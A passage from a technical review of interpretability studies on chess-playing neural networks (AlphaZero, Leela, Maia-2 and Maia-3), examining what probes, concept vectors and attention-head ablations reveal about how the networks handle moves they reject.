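McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether human chess concepts can be read from the network's activations. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position, such as whether the player has both bishops. They used 116 concepts of their own and the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, and trained a separate linear probe for each concept at each layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training. A layer outputs 16,384 numbers, and a penalty on the probe's weights made it rely on only a few of them. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw input and on random targets.

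Probes could read many concepts from the network. After 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe on layer 10 could already explain more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall score. The concept most relevant to rejected moves is whether the opponent is threatening mate in one. The probe for this concept is highly accurate, and its accuracy rises throughout the network. McGrath's group concludes that the network models the opponent's possible moves and their consequences, and has learned to look at least one move ahead.

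A mate threat refutes most legal moves at once. If Black threatens mate on g2, White's knight move to h4 loses for the same reason as every other move that ignores the threat. A network could use the threat to lower the scores of thirty moves without analysing them individually. But McGrath and colleagues did not test whether a mate threat affects any move's score.

Stockfish's general score for threats follows a different pattern. In well-trained networks, the probe reads it best at an early layer and much less well at later layers. The network may use the information and then discard it, or store it in a form a linear probe can't read. Either way, a search for refutations that covered only the last layer could miss them.

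Among the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off, it rated White too highly in 12, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The activations apparently reflect a capture that hasn't happened yet. But taking a queen is usually the best move, so these positions provide little evidence about moves the network rejects.

McGrath's group also used non-negative matrix factorisation to split each layer's activations into recurring patterns without specifying any concepts in advance. They report that the set of possible moves builds up over several layers. This is unavoidable because a convolution passes information only between adjacent squares. Each AlphaZero block contains two convolutions, so information needs at least four blocks to travel the bishop's diagonal from a1 to h8. In Leela's transformer, information about where pieces can move is already part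 of the input. The set of possible moves presumably includes moves the network later rejects, but working out where a bishop can go does not require evaluating the position that results.

### Concept vectors from better and worse lines

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, worked with lines of play that AlphaZero had considered and turned down. They wanted to find chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and humans don't, and to teach them to grandmasters. They assumed that AlphaZero prefers one line to another because of some concept, and that the concept corresponds to a direction v in the activations. To find it, they proceeded as follows:

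1. Run the tree search on a position. Take the best line and a worse line from the same tree, judged by value or number of visits.
2. Run the network on every position in both lines and record the activations, z⁺ for the better line and z⁻ for the worse one.
3. Find the vector with the smallest absolute entries that ranks the better line higher at every step t:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

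A vector of zeros would satisfy this inequality as written, so the actual computation presumably requires a margin. If the better line avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses. The method also adds worse lines that branch off later.

The researchers then kept only concepts that helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose the right moves in new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of them. They removed 27.1% of the rest for lack of novelty. Four grandmasters solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's lines and then solved new puzzles. Their scores rose by 6 to 42 percentage points, though each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total.

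These results show that AlphaZero's network responds differently to good and bad lines when it is given the positions in those lines as input. If the worse line starts with the knight's move to h4, for example, the researchers obtain z⁻ by making that move on the board and running the network on the resulting position. When the network chooses a move, it has only the position before the knight moves, and the method takes no activations from that pass. The value head results for Leela's forgotten puzzles have the same limitation.

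In one of the grandmasters' puzzles, AlphaZero plays its bishop to g5, which provokes a pawn move to h6, and only then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster moved the bishop to e3 immediately. In one critical line, White sacrifices the queen, which works because the pawn on h6 has weakened Black's king. Schut and colleagues explain that White is lost if Black's pawn isn't on h6. This is a specific reason to reject the immediate retreat, but it comes from lines that the tree search produced, and the study doesn't test whether a single pass through the network contains any of it.

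Another of their experiments does intervene on the pass in which the network chooses a move. They took 100 strategic puzzles for each theme and pushed the network's activations towards that theme's concept vector. This could increase the share of puzzles in which the policy's top move was correct, especially with vectors that had done well on test data. Wherever the top move changed from wrong to right, a move the network had previously rejected became its first choice. As with the steering experiments on Leela, this suggests that the network already had information about which moves fit the theme, though that information could still come from pattern recognition.

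The concept vectors could also support a more direct test, in which a probe receives the activations from the original position and one legal move, and predicts how strongly a concept will be present after that move. If the probe succeeded on rejected moves, and did clearly better than the same probe on an untrained network, the original activations would contain information about the positions those moves lead to.

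### Options in a network trained on human games

Maia-2 and Maia-3 learned from human games on Lichess rather than from self-play, and they predict which move a player of a given rating will make. A move's probability is therefore an estimate of how often such players choose it. Human games contain many blunders, so these networks train on far more of them than Leela does, but they learn to rank bad moves by how tempting they are rather than by how much they lose.

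Monroe and colleagues built Maia-3 with the same basic design as Leela's recent transformers. They trained a transcoder on two middle layers of Maia-3 and described the first 20 features of each layer. The order of the features is arbitrary, so the first 20 are close to a random sample. Several of these features mark possible moves. One is active on a square to which a pawn can advance to attack a bishop, and another on a square from which a knight can give check.

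The description of each feature pairs a possible move with one of its effects, and the descriptions are not limited to moves the network chooses. This would fit a network that starts by computing simple facts about many moves in parallel. However, the researchers based the descriptions on the positions that activate each feature most strongly, and they did not test whether the features change any move's score.

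They also measured how the attention weights vary. One component, the geometric attention bias, works much like smolgen in Leela. Its pattern for a given square is similar from one position to the next, with an average correlation of 0.77 over 30,000 positions, while its patterns for different squares in the same position are nearly unrelated (0.005). The other component shows the reverse, with correlations of 0.23 between positions and 0.82 between squares. Through the geometric bias, then, each square takes in information from its own fairly stable set of squares, often those a piece could reach from there. A pattern that changes so little between positions can't depend much on which move the network will choose, so this part of the computation is probably used for good and bad moves alike.

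### A head that lowers aimless knight moves

The best evidence about very unlikely moves comes from one attention head in the smallest Maia-3 model, which has 5 million parameters and eight layers. In *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3*, Litman (2026) removed head 5 in layer 5, and the logits of knight moves that fork king and queen fell by 2.78 on average. Removing any other head in that layer changed them by no more than 0.14. The logits of pawn forks hardly changed when head 5 was removed (+0.10), so the head, which Litman first took for a fork detector, seemed to be about knights.

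He then sorted knight moves in two ways. "Good" moves are the model's first choice, and "bad" moves rank tenth or lower with a probability of at most 2%. "Attacking" moves create a threat that the opponent must answer, and "quiet" moves create no new attack. He excluded captures, checks, promotions and blunders. The table shows the average change in the move's own logit when the head is removed.

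| Knight move | Quiet | Attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.30 | −0.67 |
| Bad | +0.78 | +0.27 |

The head normally lowers the logits of bad knight moves, and it lowers the quiet ones almost three times as much as the attacking ones. A logit rise of 0.78 would take a move from 0.5% to about 1.1%, an increase of only about 0.6 percentage points. Litman reports that moves by other pieces are unaffected, so a general shift in all logits can't explain the result.

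At least one network does something specific to moves near the bottom of its list. How significant this is depends on what information the head uses. To distinguish a quiet knight move from an attacking one, a network has to represent what the knight would attack from its new square, which is what the player could capture on the 3rd move. That is a small piece of a continuation, but it is also a very simple pattern (whether anything valuable is a knight's jump away from the target square), and p.b., the LessWrong critic of the look-ahead results, could easily accept it.

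The difference between good and bad moves in the table is less impressive than it looks, because Litman selected the moves by their final ranking. If a head raises some knight moves and lowers others, for whatever reason, those at the bottom of the ranking will tend to be ones it lowered. This selection doesn't obviously explain the difference between quiet and attacking moves within the bad group.

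The contribution of the head Litman calls the "knight auditor" seems to depend on whether a knight's threat is real. Litman tested empty threats, where the attacked piece is in no real danger. Removing the head raised the logits of empty attacks on queens by 0.56 and on rooks by 0.13, left those on bishops unchanged and lowered those on pawns by 0.11. If the head simply lowered the logit of every knight move by a fixed amount and added a bonus for each piece the knight would attack, the order should be the opposite. However, Litman says his rules for classifying moves could be improved.

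*Fork Around and Find Out Part 2* (Litman, 2026), an earlier post in the series, examined 500 knight moves that gave check without also attacking the queen. The model ranked only 34% of them first, but 71% became readable with the logit lens immediately after the attention step of layer 5. At least 37% of the 500 therefore became readable at this step even though the model rejected them. The layer evidently processes checks whether or not the network plays them.

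Litman left blunders out of his main comparison, so it doesn't show how the head treats a knight move that loses the knight. An aimless move, unlike a blunder, has no refutation for the network to find. The head may therefore support both sides of the dispute, since the network does compute something about hopeless moves, namely that they achieve nothing.

### The same position at different skill levels

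Changing Maia-2's rating input can turn a chosen move into a rejected one without changing the board or the network's parameters. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at its lowest rating setting and the best move at higher ones. In each position, the network therefore rejects the best move at the lowest setting and the blunder at the higher ones.

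They trained probes for 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces and control of squares. In 93.6% of the positions, the best move deals with at least one of these concepts that the blunder doesn't. The probes were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy varied by an average of only 0.57 percentage points between rating settings. Information about a threat is about as easy to read when Maia-2 falls for the threat as when it avoids it, so the presence of that information can't be what makes the network reject the blunder.

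The concepts also describe the current position, not what would follow a move. A probe may be able to compute many of them from the piece locations, which any chess network has to retain.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only Maia-2's policy head, which holds 8.2% of the model's parameters. They trained a separate head for each concept and tested it on new positions.

| Share of best moves found | Rating below 1200 | 1400–1599 | 1800–1999 |
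|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 14.4% | 62.1% | 89.4% |
| Random steering | 16.3% | 62.9% | 89.4% |
| Steering with features for the concept | 42.7% | 69.8% | 90.7% |
| Retrained policy head | 82.8% | 87.0% | 91.2% |

At Maia-2's lowest skill setting, the activations just before the policy head contain enough information to identify most of the best moves that the network rejects. This resembles the forgotten puzzles in Leela, except that Maia-2 is trained to predict human moves, and weak players do miss these.

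Each retrained head learned from positions that share a concept, so a head for threats to the queen could do well by favouring moves that save the queen. The heads did much worse on concepts they had not trained on. The experiment therefore shows only that a new final layer could find the best move with some training, not that the original network had already computed a value for that move.

*UniMaia* (2026) describes a network built on a Leela transformer that adapts its play to a text prompt. The largest changes also occur at the end of this network, in the last of its 15 layers and the policy head.

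### Blunders that depend on deeper layers

In a second study, of the 23-million-parameter Maia-3, Litman measured how deep in the network a move's score takes shape. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026), he removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 rating settings from 700 to 2500, and recorded the change Δ in one move's logit. The average depth is

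$$D = \frac{\sum_h \ell_h\,|\Delta_h|}{\sum_h |\Delta_h|}$$

where ℓ is the layer of head h. If one head in layer 2 and one in layer 5 each change the logit by 1, the average depth is 3.5. If the effect of the later head doubles, it becomes 4.

For forks that the network plays at every setting, depth increased by 0.52 to 0.88 layers from the lowest rating to the highest. Litman also followed two rejected moves in the fork positions. The probability of the most likely alternative fell from 13–15% to 6–9%, depending on the forking piece, while its depth rose by 0.22 to 0.29 layers. The most tempting move that leaves a piece hanging lost a third to more than half of its probability, and its depth rose by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. So the network relies more on later heads to score these moves even as it becomes less likely to play them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rejected moves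 get little processing of their own.

The later heads may not be computing refutations, though. The formula uses absolute values, so it doesn't distinguish heads that raise the blunder's logit from heads that lower it. It also counts changes that affect all moves equally. Quiet moves also show the trend, so part of it may be unrelated to the particular move. Keeping the signs and subtracting the average change over the other legal moves would show whether heads that specifically lower the blunder's score start to contribute at higher skill.

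The extra depth also doesn't seem to come from following longer lines. Litman compared the solutions to Lichess puzzles with the best other move in the same position. The excess increase in depth was 0.154 layers for mates in one and 0.115 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. For sacrifices, where the Leela studies found the clearest look-ahead, the excess was indistinguishable from zero.

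### Results that may depend on the architecture

The networks differ in where they keep information about a move, and this affects how far the Leela results are likely to generalise.

| Network | Learned from | Internal representation | Input to a move's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Self-play | 8×8 grid, with links between adjacent squares | Mainly the starting square, which has 73 possible outputs |
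| Leela transformers | Self-play | One vector per square, with links between any two squares | Starting square and target square |
| Maia-2 | Human games | Tokens that each cover the whole board | One vector for the whole board |
| Maia-3 | Human games | One vector per square, with links between any two squares | Starting square and target square |

In Leela, patching a move's target square has a much larger effect than patching its starting square. AlphaZero's policy head attaches each move to its starting square, so information about the move has to end up there or close by, and the starting square could well matter more in AlphaZero. AlphaZero also cannot have an attention head like L12H12 that carries information across the board in one step, although h4 and g6 are close enough for a single block of convolutions to connect them.

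How separate the reasoning pathways of rival moves are is even more likely to depend on the network's design. In BT4, moves with different squares naturally draw on different vectors, but in Maia-2 a linear layer calculates every move's score from the same 1,024 numbers, so moves can't be separated by square at the output. If the features of rival moves still interacted weakly in Maia-2, that would be much better evidence for parallel computation than the BT4 result. Litman's knight head also depends on the design, since a head can easily detect what a knight would attack when every square has its own vector and the attention can follow a knight's jump.

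Evidence that threats are readable also appears in AlphaZero and Maia-2, so it doesn't depend on square-by-square vectors. The forgotten puzzles also occur in several other Leela networks, but those networks share a training method and much of their design.

Leela's older convolutional networks would make the best comparison because they learned from the same kind of self-play as the transformers. In tests by Monroe's group, a convolutional network with 195 million parameters solved 82.1% of the puzzles in a single pass, compared with 93.5% for the transformer. Patching the continuation of a rejected move in that network, on puzzles both networks handle the same way, would show whether the effect needs attention between distant squares or comes from the training.
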